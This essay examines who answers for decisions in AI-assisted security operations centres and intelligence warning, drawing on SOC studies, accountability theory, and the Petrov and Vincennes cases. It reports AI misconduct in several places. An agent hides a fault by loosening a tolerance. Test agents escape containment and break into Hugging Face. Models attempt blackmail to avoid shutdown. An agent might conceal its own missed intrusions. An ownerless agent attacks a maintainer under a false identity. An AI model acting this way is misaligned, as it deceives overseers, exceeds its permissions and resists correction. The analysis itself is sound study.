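# Human accountability for decisions in AI-assisted security operations and intelligence warning

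## How AI is used in security operations and intelligence warning, and what accountability means there

People in security operations and intelligence warning decide whether to treat something as a threat or leave it alone. Whoever is accountable for such a decision must explain it to those entitled to ask, and bear consequences for it. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does much of the work that leads up to these decisions, both in the teams that defend computer networks and in the offices that warn governments of attack.

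### Two kinds of watch

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. UKAuthority's *NCSC updates guidance on security operations centres* describes its role as limiting the damage from attacks that get past the preventive controls. In the usual set-up, according to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a central tool collects logs, compares them with one another and with a set of rules, and issues alerts, which analysts sort.

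Suppose an employee's account logs in from Madrid and, forty minutes later, from Singapore. Security staff call this an "impossible traveller". A thief may have the password, or the employee may be using a service that disguises her location. The analyst looks up both addresses, checks what the account did next, and either locks the account or closes the ticket. Most alerts are harmless, so analysts close most tickets.

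Intelligence warning means telling someone who can act that a threat is forming, early enough for action to help. A warning office watches for steps an adversary would have to take before attacking, such as calling up reserves or moving ammunition forward. In early October 1973, Israeli military intelligence could see Egyptian and Syrian forces massing and Soviet families leaving both countries. Its leadership kept rating war as improbable until the early hours of 6 October. Egypt and Syria attacked that afternoon, while most of Israel's reserves were still at home.

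A SOC can often act on its own findings, but a warning office can usually only issue a warning, and someone else decides whether to mobilise.

### From signal to action

Security operations and intelligence warning follow the same decision chain. A person or system detects a signal, validates it by checking whether it is real and hostile, proposes a response, decides on one, and acts. *The Augmented Analyst* (Hubbard, 2026) divides the work of a security operations center (SOC) slightly differently, into collecting, detecting, triaging, investigating and responding, and reports that AI is changing all five stages.

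*2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports a survey of 444 security staff for the SANS Institute, a training organisation. It found that 79% used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow, which is fewer than half of the users. A second SANS survey, *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), found that active use of AI had risen from 50% to 78% in a year. That survey sampled 536 practitioners and had fourteen corporate sponsors, including Google and Microsoft (SANS Institute, 2026), and Bromiley works for a security vendor. The figures from these surveys are good enough to show orders of magnitude, but probably not much more.

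**Detect.** Fixed rules and older machine learning, which flags departures from normal traffic, still raise most alarms. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, have made less headway here. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations and found about half of them imagining that language models might one day spot anomalies in logs. They had two worries. The volume of logs is enormous, and an alarm ought to go off the same way every time: "You cannot roll the dice when generating alarms," one said. (The interviews began in January 2025, so some of these opinions concern models that are now well out of date.)

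Language models have advanced furthest at the validation step. Incident investigation now ranks first among uses in Bromiley's survey, replacing anomaly detection, which led a year earlier. The best close study is *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), for which Banstola, Irving and colleagues spent fourteen months inside a university's SOC and built an AI "companion" for its analysts. Given a ticket, the companion checks whether the outside address has a bad reputation, finds which machine on campus contacted it, traces that machine to its owner, and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommended action. It ran on a fairly small model on the SOC's own hardware, so its mistakes are weak evidence of how a stronger model would perform.

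Analysts kept some or all of the companion's text on 91% of 108 tickets, but they kept its verdict on only 67%. They often rejected the verdict because they had information the companion lacked. Of the alerts that it marked "uncertain" and analysts then closed as benign, 15 involved the same kind of network tunnel, which looks odd in isolation but is ordinary for a student to set up.

Analysts kept the companion's recommended action on 69% of tickets. On the other 34, they deleted it and filed a report recommending no action. Banstola and colleagues saw no case of an analyst adding or escalating an action.

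People still hold most of the authority to lock accounts, block addresses or cut machines off from the network. The most direct figures come from *Chapter 3*, a survey report by Darktrace, which sells AI defence tools, so they need some care. Of the security professionals surveyed, 70% let AI act with human approval, 13% let it only recommend, and 14% let it act independently in at least some cases. In Bromiley's survey, a lower share, 7%, described their deployment as "fully autonomous", but the two surveys asked different questions. One security chief told Thurner and colleagues that his firm, with more than 150,000 employees, had already automated part of its response to impossible-traveller alerts.

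Bromiley also asked where practitioners would trust AI decisions with no human involved. His categories fit three of the steps roughly:

| Step | Use AI for it | Confident in its decisions without a person |
|---|---|---|
| Detect (anomalies) | 39% | 29% |
| Validate (investigate an incident; confirm a real threat) | 47% | 30% |
| Act (respond to an incident) | 39% | 37% |

More respondents would trust AI to respond to an incident than to confirm that the incident is real. This is odd, because a response is only sound if the threat is real. Perhaps they were thinking of a scripted response to a threat that a person has already confirmed.

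Much less is known publicly about intelligence warning, because the agencies keep their workflows secret. The tools do broadly similar work. Software identifies vehicles and aircraft in satellite images, translates text, and summarizes reports, and some of it, such as the US military's Maven system, also proposes targets. Agencies do not disclose how often they let software rank or drop a report before an officer sees it. The cyber figures indicate the kind of thing that happens, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens in a warning office.

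### Decisions that nobody notices

Most decisions in this chain are made before anyone chooses a response, and they are easy to miss. Closing an alert is a decision that it doesn't matter. Ranking it 500th in a queue when analysts read only the first 50 has the same effect, as does filtering it out before it reaches the queue.

Security operations centres (SOCs) can't avoid filtering alerts automatically. *Carbon Filter* (2024) reports that a single customer of a system that monitors laptops and servers may face tens of millions of alerts a day. It describes a filter that looks at how a suspicious program was launched, groups similar cases, and removes those that resemble known false alarms, which it reports improves the signal-to-noise ratio sixfold. *CORTEX* (2025) describes another system that learns from analysts' past behaviour to close benign alerts by itself and escalate critical ones.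 It also recalls the breach of the American retailer Target, where a vendor's tools raised alerts that the company overlooked among many others. The case for such filters is strong, because an analyst who must look at every alert will miss things too.

Still, a wrongful closure is harder to notice than a wrongful action. If software locks the wrong account, its owner rings the help desk within the hour, but a wrongly closed alert prompts no such call, so the intruder stays and the organisation may find out months later or never. Common measurements don't help much. Crowley found that the number of incidents handled has been the SOCs' most reported metric for ten years running, and that number cannot include an incident nobody recognised. In Bromiley's survey, only 25% tracked the share of real threats that their AI caught.

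Of the companion's 108 drafts in the university study, 38 called the alert benign. The paper's counts of agreements and reversals only add up if analysts closed all 38 as benign. Analysts therefore overruled the companion on some alerts it flagged as threats, but on none it called benign. The companion may have been right about all 38, and the analysts were experienced, but the study did not check accuracy independently. The same result would be expected from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or its lack of a warning, against other available evidence.

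The analyst also deleted the companion's stated uncertainty from 26 tickets before filing them. Anyone who later asked why the SOC had closed one of those alerts would find a firmer judgement in the filed report than the draft had contained.

Patel and Weinbaum, in *When machines judge without knowing*, count "deciding when not to act" as part of an analyst's judgement, and argue that language models produce "outputs, not accountable decisions". If they are right, software that closes an alert on its own has the effect of making a decision, but no one can explain that decision at the moment it happens. The person who chose to install the software and set its threshold is probably a better one to ask.

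### In the loop, on the loop, and within limits

Three arrangements for keeping people in charge are common. With a **human in the loop**, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a **human on the loop**, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With **pre-authorised limits**, people decide in advance which actions the system may take without approval. For example, a hospital might let software lock any ordinary staff account at night but forbid it from ever disconnecting a server that runs patient monitors.

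Limits can also be built into the tools themselves. The university's companion could look up a ticket or search a log but couldn't change anything, so a bad run could waste an investigation but not alter a system. *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun, 2026) proposes a more elaborate design, in which AI plans a search and separate software checks the plan against approved templates, caps the search's duration and size, and sends sensitive searches to a person. The paper notes that read-only access can still do harm, since a search can expose private data or mislead whoever reads the result. The design has no results from a working SOC so far.

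The labels describe the formal arrangement, but practice can drift from it. One SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues that if the tool works well, someone would skip a review because it's easier, then skip it again, until the model is making more and more of the decisions "and we are not even noticing it". The labels also apply mostly to actions, so a SOC can truthfully report that a person approves every lockout while its filters discard a million alerts a night without anyone approving or monitoring the process.

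### Responsible, accountable, liable

Responsibility, accountability and liability may or may not fall on the same person, but people use the words interchangeably, which causes a lot of confusion. Suppose a clinic pays an outside firm to watch its network overnight, which is a common arrangement. The firm's analyst has **responsibility for a task**, which is to work through the queue of alerts. The firm's SOC manager chose to let software close a certain class of alert without human review. She has **accountability for that decision**, so she must be able to explain it and take the consequences. If an intruder then steals patient records, the clinic may face **liability in law** to its patients or a regulator, even though nobody at the clinic handled the alert.

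SOC staff disagree about who is accountable when AI contributes to a decision. Banstola and colleagues assume that the analyst who closes the ticket is responsible, even if the AI supplied wrong information. A security chief in the interview study was less sure, asking, "If an LLM makes a mistake, who is responsible?" and listing the analyst, the SOC manager, the chief of security and the vendor as possibilities. The chief added that customers won't care about the technology and will want someone to answer for the mistake. Other interviewees said that analysts who share a decision with an AI system feel less personally accountable for it.

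Accountability itself comes in three kinds.

- **Moral accountability** is being open to justified blame or praise for a decision. It depends on what the person knew, or should have known, and could have done.
- **Legal accountability** is the liability just described: being open to penalties, damages or orders under law.
- **Strategic accountability** is answering to political or organisational leaders and the public for what a decision does to long-term aims, including whether it escalates a conflict.

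The 1973 war shows that a leader can bear strategic accountability without legal accountability. An Israeli commission of inquiry blamed the head of military intelligence and the chief of staff, among others, for the failure to prepare. It did not find the prime minister, Golda Meir, directly responsible, and it approved of how she had acted on the morning of the attack. No court punished her, but she resigned within a fortnight of the report, under public anger at the war's losses. If the commission was right, she also bore no moral blame for the missed warning, though many Israelis disagreed.

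### Where people disagree

Could an AI system ever be accountable for a decision? Should people approve each action, or set limits in advance and let software act within them? Does anyone deserve blame when a machine makes an error that no one foresaw? Do human reviewers catch enough of the machine's errors for their approval to mean much? Who is accountable when a warning comes too late or never comes? How far does existing law apply to the people, companies and states involved? Can an institution settle who will be accountable before anything goes wrong, or will it always be dividing the blame afterwards?

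## Whether an AI system can answer for a decision

### The IBM sentence

A page that has circulated online for years begins "A computer can never be held accountable" and concludes that a computer must therefore never make a management decision. People usually credit it to a 1979 IBM training course, but nobody can now confirm that. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traced the image to a February 2017 tweet whose author said it came from internal IBM training. Someone had found the page among their father's work papers, and a flood destroyed it in 2019. An IBM archivist searched the company's collection several times without finding it, though branch offices apparently produced a lot of material that never reached the archive. IBM's website now prints the sentence, credited to "IBM Training Manual, 1979", above an article by Bonderud (2025), *AI decision-making*.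 Bonderud gives no archival reference and answers "Maybe" to the question of whether AI should make management decisions.

The page may well be genuine, but it is poor evidence of what IBM believed in 1979, so the argument on it has to stand by itself. Written out, it needs a second premise that the page leaves unstated:

1. A computer cannot be accountable for a decision.
2. Whatever makes a management decision must itself be accountable for it.
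3. So a computer must not make management decisions.

The second premise is stronger than most organisations need. They could require only that *somebody* be accountable for every such decision. Under that rule, software may close alerts if the SOC manager who allowed it to do so is accountable for the arrangement. So the IBM conclusion doesn't follow from the first premise alone.

### Four conditions

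Accountability requires someone to answer to. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, follow the political scientist Mark Bovens in calling this party the "forum". A forum, such as a court, board or regulator, can question the actor and pass judgement on its conduct. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, concludes that too much of today's AI is not accountable, because we cannot question it, discuss its answers with it or sanction it. The first of these reasons seems dated, since anyone can now question a language model, though how much its answers are worth is a separate question.

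It seems that a system can be the actor in this relationship only if it understands the norm it broke, can give its own reasons for what it did, has something to lose, and changes its conduct because it expects to answer for it.

An AI agent reviewing a clinic's security alerts overnight might close an impossible-traveller alert with the note that the employee is on a business trip, when a thief has her password. In the morning, the clinic's director would want to know what happened.

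A current language model does fairly well on the first condition. It can quote the SOC's rule on such alerts, say whether the closure broke it, and apply it to a case the rule's writers never considered. If these abilities amount to understanding a norm, the agent understands it. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that responsibility takes more than this. The paper accepts that people can judge a model's output by moral standards, but holds that a responsible agent must commit itself to something, and that models built on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, do not do so.

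The second condition causes more practical trouble. If the agent is asked why it closed the alert, it will produce a fluent paragraph about the business trip. The model generates this explanation after the event, and the explanation may or may not describe what caused the closure. Dykstra (2026) warns in *Accountable partial understanding* that such explanations can be incomplete or unfaithful to the process that produced the output, and that in security work they are easily used in place of evidence. The paper's examples include a cyber-defence agent supervised from a SOC.

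The director could test the paragraph by running the same case again without the travel record. If the agent still closes the alert, the business trip wasn't the reason, or at least wasn't needed. Logs of what the agent read and which tools it used would also help. The test and the logs together give an *account* of why the agent acted, but engineers have assembled it from outside, as they might for a failed pump.

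Machines may be able to meet this condition to some degree. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites three studies from 2024 and 2025 that found language models have some ability to report on their own internal processes. People also misreport their reasons, often sincerely, but Dykstra replies that institutions have had a long time to adapt to people. A colleague who signs off a change can be questioned, can testify, and tends to say "I don't know" when she doesn't. Current models sound almost equally confident whether or not they have good grounds.

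### Having something to lose

A human analyst who wrongly closes an alert risks their job and reputation, but when an AI agent makes a mistake, the consequences fall on the people and institutions responsible for it. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, calls this mismatch **accountability asymmetry**. His main example is an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. It can get the run to finish by loosening a numerical tolerance, but this also hides the fault that the scientists needed to see. A scientist tempted by the same shortcut knows that she may face consequences for taking it. If the agent takes it, people investigate, alter the model, restrict its tools or switch it off. These responses may prevent a repetition, but they put no pressure on the agent when it made the choice.

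Better foresight doesn't remove the asymmetry. An agent may correctly predict that the looser tolerance will hide the fault and still choose it if its deployment rewards finished runs. A SOC agent rewarded for closing tickets is in much the same position. It can predict a breach, but it has no future of its own that the breach could damage.

DeBardeleben applies this to an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days, which no person had directed step by step. DeBardeleben thinks that saying the model "went rogue", as some people did, puts accountability in the wrong place, because the agents were still pursuing the task they had been given. People at OpenAI chose to tell the agents to attempt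 advanced exploitation, to weaken their refusals and to rely on containment that failed, and those people can explain their choices.

The asymmetry's importance depends partly on how much fear of consequences makes people careful at work. DeBardeleben does not measure this effect and concedes that it is often weak. Fear does not help an exhausted analyst who misreads an alert in good faith. The asymmetry is much clearer after the mistake, when the clinic can discipline or retrain the analyst and she will remember it.

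As for the fourth condition, an agent may well work more cautiously if its instructions mention an audit. But a language model often has no memory of earlier calls unless developers add one, and DeBardeleben argues that most deployed systems have no lasting preferences about their own future. The caution presumably comes from the mention of the audit in the instructions, so it would disappear if that mention were deleted, even if the audit were still going to happen.

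### Whether optimising systems can respond to norms

DeBardeleben takes no position on what goes on inside a model. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, claims that systems like today's language models cannot respond to norms, however large or capable they become.

Sarma says that an agent governed by norms needs two capacities. The first, *incommensurability*, is the ability to treat some boundaries as absolute, so that no benefit elsewhere can justify crossing them. The second, *apophatic responsiveness*, is the ability to stop immediately when it nears such a boundary, through an alarm that interrupts its reasoning from outside. Sarma compares this to pulling one's hand off a hot stove without weighing the options.

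On this argument, standard training rules out both. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the rankings as a single score that combines accuracy, politeness and safety, and training pushes the first model towards higher scores. If accuracy adds 100 points and pleasing the user normally adds 10, the system will give up accuracy whenever doing so earns 101 points for pleasing the user. The system also never really stops, because a refusal is just the output that scored highest. "Jailbreaks" are cleverly worded requests that get a model to do what it normally refuses. Sarma thinks they work because the wording makes complying score higher than refusing.

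The argument is worth taking seriously, but it claims more than it shows.

Sarma's argument depends on the premise that maximising an objective determines everything the system does. Training does maximise a score, but a model analysing an alert runs the fixed weights that training produced and needn't calculate any score. Sarma considers the objection that humans optimise too, and replies that although evolution selected for fitness, the brains it produced follow their own internal logic and don't compute fitness from moment to moment. The same seems true of a trained network. If this distinction exempts people from the argument, Sarma needs a further reason why it doesn't also exempt machines.

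The argument is also hard to support with evidence. Sarma grants that no outside observation can establish that the internal alarm is present, even in humans, and calls the argument "constitutive rather than empirical". Observation can only show the alarm's absence, and the signs of absence in language models are flattery, invented facts, and reasoning that doesn't support its conclusion, all of which people also produce. Sarma's answer, that people have the capacity and fail to use it whereas the models never had it, assumes the point in dispute.

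Finally, the claim covers only pure optimisers, which security tools often aren't. A SOC can put separate software between the model and the firewall to block forbidden actions, however highly the model scores them. Sarma calls such a filter external management of an instrument, but leaves open whether a component outside the optimisation could supply the missing alarm in a hybrid design. The paper therefore gives good reasons to distrust a trained refusal under pressure, but it doesn't prove that no AI system could ever be accountable.

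### Companies, ships and rivers

Courts fine companies even though a company has no body and feels no remorse. The philosopher Christian List compares AI systems to companies because both are non-human agents that pursue goals. He argues that, under certain conditions, an AI system might also qualify as a responsible agent.

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) reach a similar conclusion by asking what would be useful instead of what AI is. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies assign to solve problems, and they think the bundle can be split, so an AI could have a duty to pay damages without a right to vote. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 to protect it. Maritime law has long let a claimant sue a ship, because the ship is in port while its owner may be overseas behind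 several shell companies. If no owner comes to defend the ship, the court can sell it to pay the claim, and this does not require the ship to understand the rules of navigation.

Nguyen and colleagues say that AI systems cannot be sued or experience remorse, and that no regulation can remove such conditions. That may be true of remorse, but the law determines what can be sued, and it has changed on this before. This is a weakness in the case against AI accountability.

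Nguyen and colleagues themselves describe accountability as a status that institutions confer, like being a company director. Knowing a lot about business doesn't make someone a director. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) likewise treats standing as conferred within human practices, not as a property that a system has or lacks. If so, an institution could in principle confer that status on an AI. Nguyen and colleagues add that institutions confer it on those they expect to be able to do the job. The ship is a poor model here because seizing it can provide payment but not an explanation.

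A company explains itself through people. If a regulator asks a bank why it ignored a warning, a compliance officer reads the rule, an executive gives the reasons and worries about her job, and a manager rewrites the procedure. A defender of group agency can fairly reply that a board may make a decision that no single director would have made, so the company's responsibility isn't just the sum of the directors'. But people still understand the rule and worry about the consequences, and a company run entirely by AI would have to meet the four conditions without people.

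### What such an AI would need

Arbel and colleagues propose a company called an "A-corp", which would own property, make contracts and appear in court in its own name. Humans would own it and AIs would run it, and a digital certificate would show which actions were the A-corp's.

They argue that holding only humans liable will leave too much harmful conduct undeterred. If a Wal-Mart employee murders people, it would be perverse to hold Wal-Mart liable but not the employee, who knew the plan and could easily have stopped. AI agents will also make many decisions that no owner can foresee or monitor. Any competent agent needs money and computing power to pursue its goals, so it should avoid conduct that would lose it those resources, even if it isn't conscious. If this is right, engineers and lawmakers could deliberately create the third and fourth conditions.

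To answer for a decision, an AI system would first need to persist as the same identifiable agent. In Arbel and colleagues' opening story, a householder asks an AI to speed up her internet connection, and it creates seventeen copies of itself and consults several other systems. Three months later the FBI arrives to ask about a defence contractor's network, and some of the agents involved no longer exist. A SOC agent that creates a helper for each alert and deletes it afterwards raises the same problem, since a fine can't deter a helper that no longer exists. Leibo and colleagues note that a sanctioned agent might also clone itself and carry on under new credentials, as owners of failed firms sometimes do with a "phoenix company". They discuss registration, non-transferable identities and a reputation that copies inherit.

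If an AI system were to answer for a decision, it would need assets. Leibo and colleagues borrow an idea from Roman law, under which an owner could give a slave a separate fund, the *peculium*, to do business with. The modern version would attach escrowed money or insurance to each agent. Courts could seize the money, cut the agent off from networks and computing power, or cancel its registration.

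Nobody knows whether any of this would make an agent behave better, and it could make things worse. DeBardeleben warns that a system with a strong interest in its own survival might resist shutdown or hide its defects. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments in which models, under certain conditions, attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. The danger is greatest in security work, because the agent often writes the record of its own mistakes. An agent that loses its deposit over every missed intrusion has a reason to keep intrusions out of the record. Human analysts also have a reason to hide missed intrusions, but one analyst doesn't usually write every ticket.

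### Could the owners hide behind it?

Owners could pass the risks of automation to the people it harms if the law capped their liability at the AI agent's fund, as Roman law did with the *peculium*. If the fund held £1 million and the agent's mistake cost a clinic £20 million (both figures are invented), the owner would keep the profits of automation and leave the clinic with £19 million of the loss. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes the simplest version of this danger, in which injured people win their case against an AI that owns nothing. The paper says compulsory insurance could help, but only with substantial changes to existing law. Insurance would not solve the problem in an intelligence warning office, because no payout can make up for a surprise attack.

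Lawmakers have considered making AI systems legally responsible but so far have not done so. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), the European Parliament recommended exploring a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but the European Commission's expert group advised in 2019 that liability should stay with existing people and companies. Air Canada lost a Canadian case in which it suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

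Personhood doesn't require shielding the owner, however. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) imagines an "orphan" AI that runs its own company while a parent company takes the profit, and argues that a court could still hold the parent strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault. Arbel and colleagues would hold the A-corp's owners responsible where they could reasonably have prevented the harm. That is narrower than strict liability, and an owner who foresaw little might not be held responsible.

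The hardest cases are those in which nobody can identify the AI system's owner. Nguyen and colleagues examined one in which an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, attacked the maintainer of a software project after its code was rejected. The agent used an invented human identity, and its operator could not be identified. Leibo and colleagues think such cases will become common and would sanction the agent itself. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes cutting the agent off instead. Under its design, nobody can register an agent that acts only for itself, and an agent that loses its human or corporate principal also loses its credentials, so every system covered by the scheme refuses it. That seems the better default for a SOC. If an ownerless agent has administrator access to a hospital's network, locking it out would help the hospital more than a right to sue it. The scheme's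 weakness is that it has no effect on systems outside it.

### Why accuracy doesn't settle it

Suppose the agent misses one real intrusion in a thousand, and the clinic's best analyst misses one in a hundred. That is a strong reason to use the agent, and it may even be negligent not to. But when the agent does miss an intrusion, the patients whose records were stolen still want to know why, and the agent's average miss rate doesn't explain that.

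Sarma makes a good comparison that holds despite doubts about the rest of the argument. In court, a recording and a human witness's testimony may both correctly show that the defendant was at the scene. The court can check the recording for accuracy, but the witness has also promised to tell the truth and can break that promise. Making the recording clearer improves it as evidence but does not remove this difference.

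An agent's accuracy does affect how the people who rely on it should answer for its decisions. A SOC manager who relied on a well-tested agent has a better defence than one who trusted a sales brochure. But someone must still have accepted the remaining error. Dykstra notes that an agent's "approval" makes no one responsible unless the surrounding system assigns responsibility, and that organisations often cannot say who accepted the remaining uncertainty.

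### Who may accept a risk for others

Strategic accountability depends on a mandate, which is the authority to accept a risk on other people's behalf. An AI system wouldn't gain that authority just by being able to explain itself perfectly and pay its debts.

When a government calls up its reserves, it takes people away from their work, at great cost, and may look to the other side as if it is preparing to attack. Waiting may leave the border thinly defended. Even if a warning system puts the chance of war at 20%, and its estimates prove exactly right over the years, someone must still judge whether 20% is high enough to mobilise, which depends on how much danger and disruption a population should bear. Ministers can make that judgement because voters or a parliament put them in office and can remove them. On a smaller scale, a clinic's board can accept some risk to patient records, but its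 outside SOC can do so only as far as the contract allows.

Setting an alert threshold answers the same kind of question, because it fixes how many missed threats to accept for each false alarm avoided. If an engineer leaves the threshold at its default, nobody with a mandate has made that choice. DeBardeleben rightly assigns these choices to organisations, which decide whether to deploy a system, how much authority to give it and which risks to accept.

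A state could try to give an AI system a mandate directly. Leibo and colleagues mention that the government of Albania claimed to have appointed an AI agent as minister for public procurement, as part of its anti-corruption reforms. If a contract goes badly wrong, parliament can question the prime minister and vote him out. It could also have the AI minister switched off, but that wouldn't punish the AI or explain why the contract went to that bidder.

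### What would change the answer

Legal accountability could change first, because it needs no advance in the technology. A legislature could make certain AI agents legal persons next year, and *Law at the Speed of AI* says the scheme it proposes could impose duties on them without being redesigned. To prevent owners from using this status to avoid liability, the law would have to require each agent to have an identity that survives copying and funds or insurance in proportion to the harm it could cause. Owners would also have to remain liable for any harm the agent couldn't cover.

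AI systems themselves would have to change before they could be morally accountable. Evidence that an agent's stated reasons affect its decisions is the easiest to imagine. If an agent named the business trip as its reason, and removing the trip reliably changed its verdict, even in cases designed to expose false explanations, its explanations would start to look like accounts of its decisions. A continuing identity and memory would help with the other conditions. Philosophers who require commitment, or Sarma's internal alarm, might still not be persuaded.

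Strategic accountability would change only if the people who bear the risk chose to hand the decision to an AI system and could take it back. It's hard to see why they would when they can appoint a person who uses the same system.

Researchers could already test whether giving an agent something to lose makes it more answerable. They might run two groups of SOC agents on the same network, give only one group deposits that it could forfeit, plant some intrusions, and count how many of its own misses each group reports. If the agents with deposits reported fewer of their misses, the penalty would have made them harder to hold to account.

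## Whether people should approve each action or set limits in advance

Today's AI systems cannot be held accountable for what they do, so a person must be, and people disagree about when that person should make the decision. Some want a named person to approve every consequential action just before it happens. For example, an analyst who approves the isolation of one laptop would be accountable for that isolation. Others would let the system act alone within pre-authorised limits and hold accountable whoever set them. Under this approach, a SOC manager who lets software isolate any staff laptop showing signs of ransomware is accountable for every laptop it isolates, including when she is off duty.

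### The argument for approving each action

A person who approves each action can consider unusual details of an alert that someone writing rules months earlier couldn't have known about. Patel and Weinbaum make this argument for security work. Acting too aggressively locks out legitimate users, and acting too slowly exposes personal data. The right balance depends on things like the organisation's tolerance for risk, which they think language models do not understand. They want a model's outputs treated as "inputs to deliberation". Approval also makes it easy to identify who is accountable, at least on paper, because every action is recorded with the approver's name.

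For systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act forbids acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border work. Several governments have promised to require human approval for the use of nuclear weapons. Most security operations centers say they require human approval for their actions too.

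Supporters often cite Stanislav Petrov. Help Net Security's *Who will be the Stanislav Petrov in your organization?* uses his example to argue for human judgement in cyber defence. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), which draws mainly on David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand*, Petrov was a Soviet lieutenant colonel and software engineer who spent most of his time tuning the programs behind Oko, a satellite system for detecting missile launches. The Soviet Union had put Oko into service in late 1982, before it was fully ready.

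On 26 September 1983 Petrov was the duty officer at Oko's centre near Moscow when a satellite reported a missile launch from Montana, and then four more. The alerts went to the General Staff automatically. Petrov had ten minutes to judge whether the attack was real, and he decided that it wasn't. His briefings had taught him to expect a massive attack, and five missiles were too few. He also distrusted the satellites, according to Physics Today. Ground radar showed nothing, though it would only have picked up real missiles some minutes later. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the alerts.

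Petrov's job was to validate a signal, and the Soviet leadership would have decided on the response, so he was not the man who refused to launch, as people sometimes describe him. Nobody knows what the leadership would have done if he had reported an attack. His commander praised him at first. Then investigators pressed him hard for not writing down the details as they happened, and he received no official recognition. He later said that if he had been recognized, "someone would have had to take the rap" for the faulty system, probably including influential scientists.

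### The *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, then the most advanced air-defence system in the world. Its captain, William Rogers, decided to fire during a gun battle with Iranian boats, about three minutes and forty seconds after he first heard that the aircraft might be a threat.

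Aegis had recorded its own data, so investigators could compare it with what the crew believed. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the recordings show the airliner climbing continuously. But Rogers heard that it was an F-14 fighter and, in the last half minute, that it was descending. The F-14 report came from an operator whose equipment was still receiving signals from near the airfield after the airliner had left, and probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. One officer jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard.

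When Rogers gave the order, the system showed the aircraft at about 12,000 feet and climbing. Several crew members remembered it at about 7,800 feet. Investigators concluded that one of them was recalling the altitude of the falling wreck 33 seconds after the missiles hit. They also suspected "scenario fulfillment", in which a crewman who already believed the aircraft was an F-14 unconsciously distorted later readings to fit that belief. They thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone.

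In *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history, Cox (2018) explains the word "descending" differently. The computer had reassigned one of the airliner's track numbers, 4474, to an American jet over the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked about 4474, he got a correct answer about that jet instead of the airliner. *The Vicennes incident*, a paper from the Naval Postgraduate School, examines a similar possibility. The official investigators ruled out a mix-up of tracks on the data link between ships, but that doesn't rule out Cox's explanation, and their own timeline has an operator calling up track 4474 for five seconds. If Cox is right, the system's design contributed to the crew's mistake.

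Rogers told the task force commander that he intended to fire, and the commander approved after telling him to warn the aircraft first. But the commander had no usable live data link, so he had to rely on Rogers's description of the situation. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, had judged from his own radar that the aircraft was an airliner. Cox says the captain kept this to himself because he assumed that *Vincennes* had better information.

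The investigators found no negligent or culpable conduct by the crew. According to a memo in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the Defense Secretary ordered an administrative censure withdrawn, and Rogers later received the Legion of Merit. A year earlier, the crew of another American ship in the Gulf, USS *Stark*, had failed to defend it against an Iraqi aircraft, whose missiles killed 37 of them. The Navy relieved the *Stark*'s captain of command and reprimanded him. The investigators thought the *Stark* was on Rogers's mind. Because a named person had approved the shot, it was clear who had to explain it, but the different consequences for the two captains gave other captains a reason to fire when in doubt.

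### What the two cases can prove

Petrov corrected a machine's mistake, while the crew of the *Vincennes* acted against accurate data. These cases show that people can correct an error or introduce one, but two cases can't show which happens more often. Both are famous because of how they ended, and nobody counts the times a duty officer dismissed an alarm and nothing came of it.

Neither case tests an automatic system. The investigators imagined a captain who read the data correctly. But software set to fire on any unidentified aircraft that did not respond to warnings and came within ten miles would also have shot down the airliner. A programmer could have written Petrov's main reason, that five missiles were too few, into Oko as a rule.

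The cases suggest, but do not establish, that an approver needs a way to check the system's output, knowledge of its weaknesses, and enough attention to use both. Petrov had a second source of evidence and knew the software's weaknesses from working on it. Rogers was fighting a battle and had only his crew's reports to go on.

### The argument for limits

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in detail for deciding in advance. They consider AI agents that take long series of small actions, such as one that handles dozens of messages an hour for a research leader. Approving every reply would deprive her of the agent's benefit, but if she only reviews general patterns, she may learn too late that the agent has cut a student off from supervision by refusing meetings.

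So before the agent starts, she writes what they call a *normative agenda*, which sets out the agent's purpose, what it may do, which considerations should guide it, and when it must hand over to her. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises the agenda. A SOC manager could do the same. Her agenda might let the agent isolate staff laptops, but never servers, to stop an intruder spreading. It might also require the agent to avoid isolating on-call doctors' laptops where it can, and to call her before isolating more than twenty laptops in an hour.

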